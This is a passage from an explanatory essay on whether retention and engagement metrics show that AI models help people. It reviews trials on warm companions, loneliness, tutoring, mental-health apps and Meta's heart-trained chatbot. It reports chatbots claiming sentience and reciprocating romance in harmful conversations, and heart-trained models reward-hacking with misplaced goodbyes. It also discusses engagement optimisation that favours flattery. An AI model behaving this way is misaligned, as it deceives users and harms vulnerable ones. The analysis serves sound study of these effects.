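Suppose B = 3. In the first week, w = 0.1 and P = 1, so the user prefers the flattering assistant (0.3 < 1). After three months, w has risen to 0.3 and P has fallen to 0.5. Without attachment (A = 0), the user now prefers the candid assistant (0.9 > 0.5), and the three-month figure corrects the one-week figure. But if A has grown to 0.6, the user stays with the flattering assistant (0.9 < 1.1), and the three-month figure is as misleading as the one-week figure.

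### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but people can keep wanting something they no longer like, such as a phone game they still open weeks after they stopped enjoying it. In severe cases, such as drug addiction, people carry on despite serious harm. More commonly, the harm is milder, and the activity takes up time they would have been better off spending asleep or with friends.

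A return visit is a sign of wanting to use the assistant, whereas a thumbs-up is closer to a sign of liking it. If wanting can grow while liking fades, retention may stay steady after users have stopped getting much from the assistant.

### Four weeks with a warm or a cold assistant

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) tested whether this happens with AI by varying how strongly a model's replies encouraged a relationship with the user. The researchers used a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers added to a model's internal state to push its replies toward some trait. Adding more of the pattern strengthens the trait and subtracting it produces the opposite, so they could vary the dose as in a drug trial.

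Kirk and colleagues made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, a model that was already well behind the best ones. The warmest version joked, talked about feelings and experiences it claimed to have, and showed a personal interest in the user. The coldest was formal and impersonal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned half to discuss personal and emotional topics and half to discuss government policy. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered another survey about a month later.

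The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones. Participants gave all of these ratings on scales from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Average lead of the warm versions | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | 7.4 points | Shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 points (not significant) | No significant change |
| How well it understood the user | 10.3 points | Shrank |
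| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points | Grew slightly |

The warm versions' lead in engagingness shrank partly because people tired of them, and their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session. Slightly more than half of the change came from the cold versions, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per session. Fading novelty can't explain that rise. People may have learned to appreciate a businesslike assistant, or they may have got used to it.

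At that pace, a company that ended its test after two weeks would still have seen a lead of about 8 points. If the trend had continued, the lead would have vanished a little over two weeks after the trial ended, and a longer test would have corrected the first impression. The helpfulness ratings would have corrected it without the wait, since they showed no advantage for the warm versions at any stage.

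Wanting followed a different pattern. The sadness in the table's last row, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, rose by about 1.9 points a week with every version, and slightly faster with the warm ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the assistant, so it may reflect sadness about the ending more than steadily growing attachment. People who had used a warm version were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no detectable effect on this inclination a month later.

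The researchers also used a measure that didn't rely on self-reports. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them the chance to say goodbye to the AI, which took extra time for no extra pay. About 44% did so, and the odds were about twice as high as among people who had only one session. However, the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two studies, and across all doses the warm versions didn't get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones.

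Kirk and colleagues estimated trends in liking and wanting for each participant to see whether the two separated within individuals. For 23% of participants, liking fell while separation distress rose, a pattern the researchers describe as a sign of dependency forming. Liking fell for about 41% of participants and distress rose for about 68%, so if the two were unrelated, roughly 28% would have shown both by chance (0.41 × 0.68). Liking and wanting therefore moved together somewhat more often than chance would predict. The combination of falling liking and rising distress also occurred among people who used the cold versions.

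The comparison between versions is better evidence because Kirk and colleagues assigned both the version and the topic at random, so the differences are causal. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. Between people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version and people who discussed policy with a cold one, the difference was one in 11.

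Engagingness, separation distress and the wish for future companionship all peaked at the moderately warm version, and people liked the warmest version less. When the researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale, the typical 2025 model was closer to that moderate level than to the extremes. A company that made its assistant warmer until the ratings stopped rising would end up near the level of warmth that produced the most attachment.

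In the four-week trial, people felt better immediately after talking to a warm version, but this effect faded over the month. At the end, the warm and cold groups did not differ detectably in emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social contact). Talking about emotional topics left people with slightly worse emotional health than talking about policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The trial doesn't show whether a month with an assistant is better than a month without one, since every participant had one.

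Kirk and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for each completed week, so attendance doesn't show who would have come back unpaid. The trial shows that liking can fade while signs of wanting grow. It is still unclear whether that is enough to keep people returning for months.

### Comfort in the first week and loneliness after a month

Short studies tend to find that companion chatbots help. In experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, talking to a friendly, empathetic chatbot for 15 minutes reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Talking to it every day for a week brought similar relief. The researchers limited their claim to "the time scales of a day and a week", the Stanford Social Innovation Review reports.

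A much larger four-week experiment found the opposite. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a random half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice, while the other half carried on as usual. By the end, the AI group was lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the study had 12,365 participants and that the AI group rated their conversations as enjoyable.

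These results are compatible. Each conversation can relieve loneliness for an hour while the habit replaces some dinners with friends, and a survey straight after the conversation would measure only the relief. Of these studies, the French experiment comes closest to testing whether personal conversations with AI benefit people, because its control group lived as before. But many of its participants wouldn't have chosen to have these conversations, and people who seek out an AI to talk to may benefit more. With more than 12,000 participants, even a very small effect can be statistically significant.

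One study did observe whether people continued once they no longer had to. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing a one-sentence diary entry each day. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and they were also the most likely to continue afterward. People kept doing what had helped them, as the argument from users' choices predicts. This is an easier case for that argument than most, though, because a fellow student who has become a friend will also text first, and because the students weren't choosing between two assistants.

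In a four-week trial with 981 people, researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). In the revised version of the paper, none of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever condition they were in.

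That last finding is only a correlation, though it is often quoted as evidence that heavy use is harmful. The researchers assigned the kind of chatbot at random but let participants decide how much to use it, and someone having a lonely month may talk to a chatbot more because of the loneliness. The finding still counts against reading high use as a sign that users are thriving, since the people with the highest engagement in this trial had the worst outcomes.

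### Two weeks without an assistant

Trials that give people a chatbot mostly show how it affects new users or new habits. To study people who have used one for years, researchers can run a deactivation experiment, in which they randomly assign existing users to stop using the product for a time. Economists have done this with Facebook and Instagram, and found that stopping can improve people's well-being and lead them to socialize more offline.

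Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 625 American ChatGPT users in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. Of these users, 84% used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only about 3% of their conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. A browser extension blocked more than thirty AI assistants for two weeks in one group and for one day in the control group. The one-day block made the two groups' experiences more alike, to reduce the chance that people in the two-week group would report an improvement just because they thought the researchers expected one.

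Loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group than in the control group, which is a small effect. A random person from the two-week group would be less lonely than a random person from the control group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the break had no effect. People in the two-week group also saw others in person more often and felt better supported. Some wrote that they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked an AI.

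The break had no significant effect on people's emotional state, their broader well-being or the time they spent working. Two weeks after the break ended, the two-week group was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the control group. By then its members reported using AI less than the control group did, but the usage records that some of them shared showed no significant difference.

The reduction in loneliness after a break from ChatGPT was larger for people with older accounts and had no relation to how many minutes a day they used it. This counts against treating long retention as a sign of benefit. Time spent would not have identified the people who gained most from a break either.

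However, the result has a less troubling explanation. Zhao and colleagues could randomly assign the break, but they couldn't randomly assign account age, and people who signed up early may differ from later users in other ways. For example, they may be more likely to work alone at a computer, and so have more to gain from a reason to talk to somebody.

The experiment also doesn't show that these users would be better off without an assistant. Loneliness is only one part of how well a person's life is going. The unchanged working time doesn't mean that the assistants were useless at work, since people may have worked the same hours and finished less without them. The researchers accepted only people willing to stop using assistants for $40 a week, which excluded many of those who value them most. More of the control group (26%) than of the two-week group (14%) missed the final survey. Zhao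 and colleagues adjusted for this, but no adjustment can fully recover what the missing people would have answered.

### A year with a companion app

The studies covering the longest periods of use are surveys, and their findings are correlational. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 users (Stanford, 2026) of Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026 under a different title. Users with fewer friends and relatives to rely on were more likely to use the app for companionship. Companionship use was associated with lower well-being, especially among people who used the app intensively, confided in it a lot and had little support from other people.

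A single survey can't show which came first, so the same team ran a second study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Of these, 331 still used the app, a retention rate of about 75%. The rate among all users is probably lower, because people who had lost interest in the app had less reason to answer a second survey about it.

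People who kept up intensive use over the year reported lower well-being at the end, after the researchers adjusted for their well-being at the start. They also spent less time with others in person, which statistically accounted for most of the link between use and well-being. The associations were small. The researchers measured time with others in the same survey as the later use, so people may have turned to the app because they were already seeing less of their friends. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes another year-long study in which loneliness predicted later chatbot use and chatbot use predicted later loneliness, so each may contribute to the other.

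The follow-up also recorded who kept using the app. Intensive use at the start predicted staying, but neither using the app mainly for companionship nor confiding in it did. Habit and enjoyment both fit these results better than emotional attachment. If attachment were the main reason people stayed, we would expect those who came for company to stay longest, whereas people who simply like an app use it a lot and keep it.

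However, the users who stayed came to describe the app in more social terms. At the start, 173 of the 331 described a use that involved companionship, and a year later 217 did. Retention metrics count a person as a satisfied user throughout, even if they came to write stories with a fictional detective and now mostly tell the detective about their day.

### Dependence without addiction

The terms "attachment" and "addiction" may overstate what these studies have shown. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, of 12 studies of people's bonds with chatbots and robots. In attachment theory, a person is attached to someone if they want to stay close to them, turn to them when distressed, draw on them for the confidence to explore the world, and suffer when separated from them. Addiction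 requires that a person lose control over an activity, let it crowd out the rest of life, or continue it despite real harm. The reviewers concluded that the 12 studies established neither attachment nor addiction.

The records of the review's original literature search had not survived, so the reviewers had to reconstruct the set of studies, which they don't present as complete. The review also covers work only up to 2025, so it doesn't include the French experiment or Zhao's. Its standard is still useful for judging newer research. Kirk's measure of separation distress covers one of the four parts of attachment with one survey question, and feeling a little sad when a four-week study ends is very different from what a child feels when a parent leaves. Kirk and colleagues note that their participants did not show the loss of control that marks severe dependency. *Addicted, attached, or just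 delegating?*, another review from 2026, points out that chatbot addiction has no official diagnosis.

Long retention can still overstate how helpful an assistant is if a fair number of people keep coming back for reasons other than benefit, even if they aren't addicted. Someone might ask an assistant what to cook every evening because they did so yesterday, without being addicted or attached to it. If they would enjoy asking their sister more, their visits overstate what the assistant does for them. The review therefore makes addiction a less likely explanation for long retention, but it does almost nothing to rule out ordinary habit.

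### What a longer window corrects and what it adds

Waiting for three months removes most of the effect of curiosity and gives people time to discover some faults, such as a diet plan that doesn't work. If many users leave after a promising start, that is good evidence that the assistant was worth less to them than it first seemed. Waiting doesn't help with faults that users never discover. For the man who walked out of his sister's birthday dinner, w stays at zero however long the company waits.

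A longer window also gives habits and attachment time to form and the user's alternatives time to change. In the formal model, a person opens the assistant when they expect more from the visit than from whatever else they could do. Suppose an evening with the assistant is worth 5 to someone and an evening with friends is worth 6, so they see their friends. During a busy month they talk to the assistant instead, the friends stop inviting them, and an evening spent trying to arrange something is now worth only 4. From then on the person chooses the assistant every time, and correctly, because 5 is more than 4. The company would see excellent retention even though the value of the user's evenings had fallen from 6 to 5.

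The findings on loneliness give this worry some empirical support, but the effects in Zhao's experiment were small, and no study has yet followed randomly assigned users long enough to see whether friendships lapse. An assistant could also have the opposite effect. If it helps a shy person write to an old friend, that person has better alternatives to the assistant and might use it on fewer evenings.

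Measuring over months also makes it harder to tell what caused a result. Companies update their assistants often, so a user who is still active after three months may have used several versions, and the company can't attribute their continued use to any one version. To isolate the effect of an update, the company would have to keep a random group of users on the old version for the whole period, withholding improvements from them while rivals release theirs. A two-week test avoids this problem, but it takes place while novelty is strongest.

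## Differences between experts, learners and people in distress

Even over the same period, a return visit means different things from different people. An accountant, a schoolgirl and a man who can't sleep may all open the same assistant one night, and the company will count three returning users. The accountant is checking a tax rule and would notice if the answer were wrong. The schoolgirl wants the answer to a homework question and can't tell whether it is right. The man wants company while his friends are asleep, and he will probably stay longer than he means to.

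In the earlier models' notation, the schoolgirl has a low w because she notices little of what a better answer would do for her. The man has a low W because he has nothing better to do with the time, and a high p because each reply easily draws him into another. Of the three, the accountant's visit is therefore the best evidence that the assistant gives good answers.

### Who notices a wrong answer

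Suppose an assistant gets 20 out of 100 answers wrong. An expert who catches 80% of the errors notices 16, while a beginner who catches 10% notices two. If a new version halves the error rate, the expert notices eight fewer errors and the beginner notices one fewer. A rise in use among experts after an update is therefore better evidence that the answers improved than the same rise among beginners.

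But experts' repeated use of an assistant doesn't show that it is good for beginners. A lawyer may find a draft contract with one bad clause useful, because she can delete the clause in a minute and still save an hour. A tenant may sign the same draft without noticing the clause. Both may use the assistant again, the lawyer because the draft helped and the tenant because nothing has gone wrong yet.

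Expertise also has to cover what the expert is judging. The experienced developers in METR's first trial could tell whether their code worked, but they misjudged whether AI had saved them time.

### Better practice and worse exams

A correct answer can also be the wrong kind of help for learners. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey in fall 2023. In each of four 90-minute math sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practiced it and then took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

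The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three kinds of practice. One group had only books and notes. Another also had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, much like ChatGPT at the time. The last group had a tutor based on the same model, with the correct solutions in its instructions and a directive to give hints instead of answers. This table combines the average scores for the group without AI with the estimated effects of the two AI tools, as reported in the trial's working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

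| Practice with | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor that gives hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor raised practice scores by 127% and made no significant difference to exam scores. A company that judged either product by how many problems students solved while using it would have considered it a great success.

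The students didn't notice the problem. Those with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, and those with the tutor thought they had done significantly better. Asking the students to rate the products would not have corrected the misleading practice scores.

The students were also poor at catching the chatbot's errors. Their most common message was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers sent it repeatedly for each problem, the chatbot was right only 51% of the time. On problems it always got right, the chatbot raised practice scores by about 36 points. On problems where its reasoning always failed, the estimates imply that students scored about 9 points lower than those without AI, as we would expect if many copied its answers.

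Today's models make far fewer mistakes in high school math, but that probably wouldn't have prevented the drop in exam scores. The drop hardly depended on how often the chatbot had been wrong about the matching practice problem. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the students learned less mainly because they used the chatbot as a crutch, which would be even easier with a more accurate chatbot.

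Many colleges in the United States let new students retake a math placement test after practicing online. According to FutureEd, students have solved more word problems correctly in unsupervised practice since ChatGPT appeared, but their success on such problems in supervised tests has fallen from about 80% to about 60%. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in schooling may explain part of the fall.

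An adult who only needs the area of an oddly shaped room loses little by being given the answer, but a schoolgirl with an exam in June needs to learn how to work it out herself.

### Two tutors, with very different use

Companies have since built tutors meant to avoid the crutch problem, and two randomized trials measured both how much students used them and how much they learned. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google & Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone in which teachers built lessons around a version of Gemini that guides students with questions. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor that coaches students in Khan Academy's online exercises without giving them the answers.

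| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in grades 7 and 8 | Low-performing students in 18 middle schools |
| Length | Eight weeks of lessons | Two years |
| Who decided when to use the AI | Mostly the teacher | Mostly the student |
| Use | About 15 hours on average; 69% of students reached 12 hours | 96% tried it; the median student messaged it on a third of practice days |
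| Gain in math | 0.26 standard deviations over the trial | 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year |

A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49, but a gain near the middle of that range would be large for eight weeks.

In Google & Fab AI's trial, researchers randomly assigned classrooms to use Gemini or not, but didn't randomly assign some of them to use it for longer. Google & Fab AI say that students learned more when they used the tutor more, citing a gain of 0.016 standard deviations per additional hour. But the overall gain divided by the average 15 hours is about 0.017, so the hourly figure seems to be much the same result expressed per hour. The trial is good evidence that the lessons worked, but not that a sixteenth hour would have helped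 as much as the first.

The hours in Sierra Leone are also weak evidence of what students wanted, because teachers scheduled them. Teachers did report that students rushed to class and asked for more time with Gemini. The research team saw "just as much promise" in these signs of engagement as in the test results, which seems too generous, since the students in Turkey might have been just as keen on the plain chatbot.

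Students who started with stronger math gained much more from an hour of use, a difference that a record of hours would not show. The gain was 0.195 larger for each additional standard deviation in a student's starting math level. If the average student gained 0.26, a student who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and one who started one standard deviation below gained about 0.06.

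In the Tennessee study, nearly every student tried the tutor, which would look like success in a report on adoption. But Oreopoulos and Low found that the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, which is when a tutor should be most useful. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. *One Click Away* reports gains similar to those from Khan Academy practice without AI, so the exercises probably produced most of the improvement.

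Low use doesn't show that the tutor was bad, either. Refusing to give answers may make a tutor both useful and unpopular. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student who wants a good tutor, but that most students don't use it that way.

### A month with a mental-health assistant

People in distress may have good reason to come back often, and frequent visits may then go with recovery. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, looked for this link among 1,284 new users of Ash, a mental-health support chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Users answered a few questions in the app at the start and after four weeks.

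The last four columns of the table show how much each kind of use helps predict the later score, as a percentage of the variation that remains after accounting for the starting score.

| Measure (scale) | Start | Week 4 | Active days | Sessions | Minutes | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (0–10) | 4.96 | 5.46 | 1.05% | 0.97% | 0.86% | Not significant |
| Satisfaction with relationships (1–9) | 4.50 | 5.03 | 1.15% | 1.00% | 0.92% | Not significant |
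| Sleep quality (0–10) | 4.38 | 5.02 | 1.11% | 0.88% | 0.71% | Not significant |
| Days out of the house in the past week (0–7) | 4.83 | 5.10 | 0.64% | 0.76% | 0.58% | Not significant |
| Sense of working with Ash toward shared goals (1–5) | 3.38 | 3.64 | 2.15% | 1.91% | 1.98% | 1.63% |

Users improved a little on every measure. Those who used Ash on more days, in more sessions or for more minutes tended to have slightly better scores at the end than others who started at the same level. Ten extra active days were associated with life satisfaction about a quarter of a point higher on the eleven-point scale. The number of messages predicted only how people felt about working with Ash, which is a reason not to treat a good opinion of the assistant as a sign of recovery.

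The study also asked users whether they had special abilities that others lack, because a flattering chatbot might inflate their self-image, but the average answer didn't change.

Van Swearingen and colleagues suggest encouraging users to return regularly rather than to talk at length. Their results give little support to that advice, since total minutes predicted the outcomes almost as well as active days did, and the researchers didn't test the length of individual sessions. The minutes are also hard to interpret because users may have left the app open for some of that time without using it. The median user spent 2,341 minutes in the app and the median number of messages was 510, which suggests about one message every four and a half minutes.

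More importantly, these links are only correlations. The study had no control group, and people often look for help at a low point and then recover somewhat without it. Those who felt better may have kept using Ash because they credited it with the improvement, rightly or wrongly. The study also included only people who answered the week 4 questions, and they used Ash more than a random sample of its users did. All four researchers work for Slingshot AI or have received money from it.

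### Regular visits from people who feel worst

A study of another app found that regular users were doing worse. In *Patterns of Engagement With an AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health*, McAlister, Jewell and Huberty matched survey answers from 112 people to their records from Mental, an app aimed mainly at men. They grouped users by whether their sessions tended to be long or short, and by whether the sessions were spread evenly over time or came in bursts.

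People with long sessions in bursts had the mildest symptoms, averaging 3.5 out of 24 for depression and 2.7 out of 21 for anxiety. People with short, regular sessions had the worst, at 10.6 and 10.0. Those with long, regular sessions used the app the most, averaging about 17 hours in total, and had more symptoms than people who came in bursts.

This need not contradict the Ash study, which measured change rather than how people were doing at one moment. Suppose one man uses an app every day while his depression score falls from 12 to 10, and another uses it twice a year and stays at 3. The daily user has improved more but still feels much worse. People may use an app regularly because they are unwell, and McAlister and colleagues consider this as plausible as the pattern of use affecting symptoms.

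The researchers can't distinguish between these explanations with their survey data, and their result depends on the session cutoff. The four groups include only people with at least five sessions. When the researchers included everyone with at least two, the differences between the groups shrank and were no longer significant.

The survey gives little support to the idea that people mostly left because they felt better, which could have made low retention a good sign for such an app. The 13 respondents who had tried Mental only once had the highest average depression score, 12.1. They may have left because it didn't help, or because they were too unwell to keep using it.

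### The longest conversations

Length can be a more worrying sign when a person is losing touch with reality. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* linked romantic messages and false claims of sentience to longer conversations. It used the records of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Their 4,761 conversations contained more than 391,000 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o.

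Half of these conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was about 82, so a small number must have been very long. A company that monitored only the typical conversation would have noticed nothing unusual about these users.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* used an AI model to label every message, then estimated how much longer a conversation continued after each kind, allowing for how far along it already was. It found that in the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest itself and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

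These are also correlations, and everyone in the study reported harm, so it can't show how often romance and long conversations go together in people who aren't harmed. Someone writing a love story with a chatbot might produce similar figures. Still, a metric that rewards long conversations would have given some of the most harmful ones very high scores.

### When there is nowhere else to go

Some people keep using an assistant because they can't get the help they would prefer. Most of the 18 people interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* had started with practical tasks, such as work assignments, and drifted into talking about their feelings. Several had given up therapy because of the cost. One couldn't afford $200 a session, or even an online therapy service's reduced rate. Another wished they had a person to talk to instead of a bot.

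When people in distress who can't afford a therapist use an AI assistant, their visits show that it is better than what they would otherwise have, which may be nothing. Taking it away could therefore leave them worse off. A visit from someone who could afford a therapist but chose the assistant would be much stronger evidence that it helps, but the company's metrics would count both visits the same way.

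### How a few heavy users shape the averages

Companies usually see combined engagement figures for experts, learners and people in distress, and the totals depend mostly on the heaviest users. McAlister, Jewell and Huberty's *Real-World Engagement With a Generative AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* covers 5,082 paying users of Mental. A quarter of them had ten or more sessions and accounted for roughly 80% of all sessions.

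People came back after 92.6% of sessions, but 30.6% of users never returned after their first. The first figure counts sessions, so it gives more weight to frequent users. Someone with 100 sessions adds 99 returns and at most one departure, while someone who leaves after the first session adds only one departure.

Users returned even after about 88% of the sessions they rated one star out of five. This may mean that people go back to an assistant that has just let them down, perhaps because they need help and have no alternative. But heavy users dominate this figure as well, and a regular user may give a bad session one star without thinking badly of the app. Each additional star was still associated with 35% higher odds of returning, though that estimate covers only the 39% of sessions for which the researchers had both a rating and the user's background details.

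Average ratings have the same weakness. Suppose 50 people try an assistant once, give it one star and leave, while ten people have 30 sessions each and always give it five stars. The average over all 350 ratings is 4.4 stars, although five out of six people disliked it.

A change can also raise average use while making the assistant worse for most users. For example, a company might add small talk and follow-up questions to every answer. Of 100 users, 90 come with quick practical questions. The extra text wastes their time, so they take some of their questions elsewhere. The other 10 like to chat, and they visit so much more that average use rises.

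| | Users | Monthly visits each, before | Monthly visits each, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical users | 90 | 4 | 3 |
| Chatty users | 10 | 40 | 55 |
| Average of all users | 100 | 7.6 | 8.2 |

Average visits rise by 8%, although the assistant has become worse for nine users out of ten. Monthly retention doesn't fall, because everyone still visits at least once a month. The median user's visits drop from four to three, so the median would have revealed the problem. But the median wouldn't show whether the ten chatty users are better off, since they may be having more fun or may be lonely people who now go out less.

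### Children and teenagers

The choices of minors are weaker evidence of benefit than those of adults. A 13-year-old has had less practice at working out what they want and judging whether they got it, and adults often decide which software they use and when. (Whether the law should protect them from some assistants is a separate question.)

Adults also influence how much children use an assistant. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes two trials of an AI reading program in elementary schools. Although the schools had set time aside for it, nearly half of the children who were meant to use it alone never did, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. A human tutor who kept them engaged added one to four minutes. Because the children used the program so little, these figures are better evidence of whether young children will work alone at a screen than of how well the program teaches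 reading.

Many teenagers like talking to other kinds of AI. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* cites one survey that found 52% of American teenagers regularly use AI for companionship, and another that found 13% use it for emotional support. The students in Turkey were teenagers too, and they couldn't tell that the plain chatbot had left them less prepared for an exam they took the same day.

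## What happens when assistants are trained or selected on engagement

The chatbot in the Turkish schools gave students false confidence by accident. A company that trains its assistant to please users, or launches whichever version brings back the most users, may produce the same effect far more reliably. A metric can track helpfulness while the company only monitors it, then stop tracking it once the company tries to raise it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control.

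The law holds because there is usually more than one way to raise a metric, and optimization favors the easiest. Suppose an assistant's retention score is the sum of its helpfulness and its flattery, which vary independently. While nobody is trying to raise retention, versions of the assistant vary more in helpfulness (a standard deviation of 2 points) than in flattery (1 point). The correlation between retention and helpfulness is then 0.89, and on average four fifths of any lead in retention comes from helpfulness.

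The company then starts training for retention, and flattery is easier to produce than correct answers. Once versions differ by 4 points in flattery, the correlation between retention and help drops to 0.45, and help accounts for only a fifth of any lead in retention. Users respond to help and flattery as they did before, so the old data showed no sign of this drop. In this example, higher retention still means somewhat more help, but it can mean less if flattery also crowds out useful criticism.

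### Training on a signal and choosing between versions

Engagement can shape an assistant during training or at launch. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a reward signal scores them, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. In an A/B test, the company compares finished versions and launches one.

Training on an engagement metric optimizes for it much more strongly than using the metric to choose between versions in a test. A training run at Meta picked the best-scoring of four replies about a million times, whereas a test of two versions produces one decision. Training can also create behavior that no engineer would have proposed, while a test can only choose among versions that engineers have already built.

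An A/B test can use return visits, but they are difficult to train on. If someone receives 200 replies in two weeks and then comes back, the company has one data point for all 200 and can't tell which replies led the person to return. A heart reaction applies to a single reply and arrives within seconds. *Position* argues that training therefore drifts toward quick, plentiful signs of approval, even when developers care about slower outcomes such as regret or progress toward a goal.

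### Meta's experiment with hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained versions of its chatbot, Meta AI, to earn more hearts, which users give by pressing and holding a reply. About one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers wanted a signal that was common enough to learn from, easy to interpret and linked to lasting satisfaction.

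To check the last of these, they looked at which new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. Users whose share of hearts on day one was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and the same difference in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

A user who gives a heart to one in ten replies is ten points above a user who gives none. If 30% of the users who gave none stayed, 8% higher odds would mean that about 31.6% of those who gave a heart to one in ten did. The link is weak, and it is only a correlation. Han and colleagues controlled for how many messages people sent on their first day, but someone who already likes the app will probably both give hearts and return. Making a reply more likely to get a heart may therefore have no effect on whether that person comes back.

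The researchers then built a reward model, a separate AI model that scores replies, to predict which ones would get a heart. They trained it on a million examples, 100,000 of which had hearts. When it compared a reply that had a heart with one that didn't, it scored the first higher 85% of the time. Its average scores also predicted changes in how often real users gave hearts across ten versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95. Meta hadn't trained any of those ten versions directly to earn hearts.

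Meta then trained three versions of a Llama model, rewarding all three for helpfulness and safety using reward models that had learned from expert annotators' judgments. It also rewarded two of them for predicted hearts, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, compared with 0.7 for helpfulness. Each version then answered at least a million messages from randomly assigned users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
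|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | About 1,000 | About 1,097 (+9.7%) | About 1,280 (+28%) |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise amounts to about 280 more hearts per million replies. The confidence interval is 19% to 37% for this rise and 1% to 19% for the smaller one. Both intervals should probably be wider, because the calculation treats every message as independent, but one enthusiastic user may give many hearts.

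Han and colleagues report the drops in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of such a score is arbitrary, but the differences between scores can be interpreted. With this type of reward model, if one answer scores d points higher than another, the odds that an expert prefers it are about e^d to 1. The larger drop of 0.25 points therefore means that experts would prefer the original version's answer roughly 56% of the time. For the smaller drop, the figure is about 52%, so both losses were modest.

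The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, where users have little to judge a reply by except how it makes them feel.

The oddest change was that trained versions said goodbye at the wrong times. People often use a heart to end a conversation warmly, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. In one example, a trained version answered a greeting by telling the user it had been nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day. The version with the largest weight on hearts said goodbye repeatedly to someone typing gibberish. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning a model earns its reward in a way its developers didn't intend.

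Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Training for session length would probably have produced more questions and fewer goodbyes. The side effects depend on which metric a company chooses, and some of these effects make an assistant do less to keep users talking.

### Why predicting hearts is not measuring help

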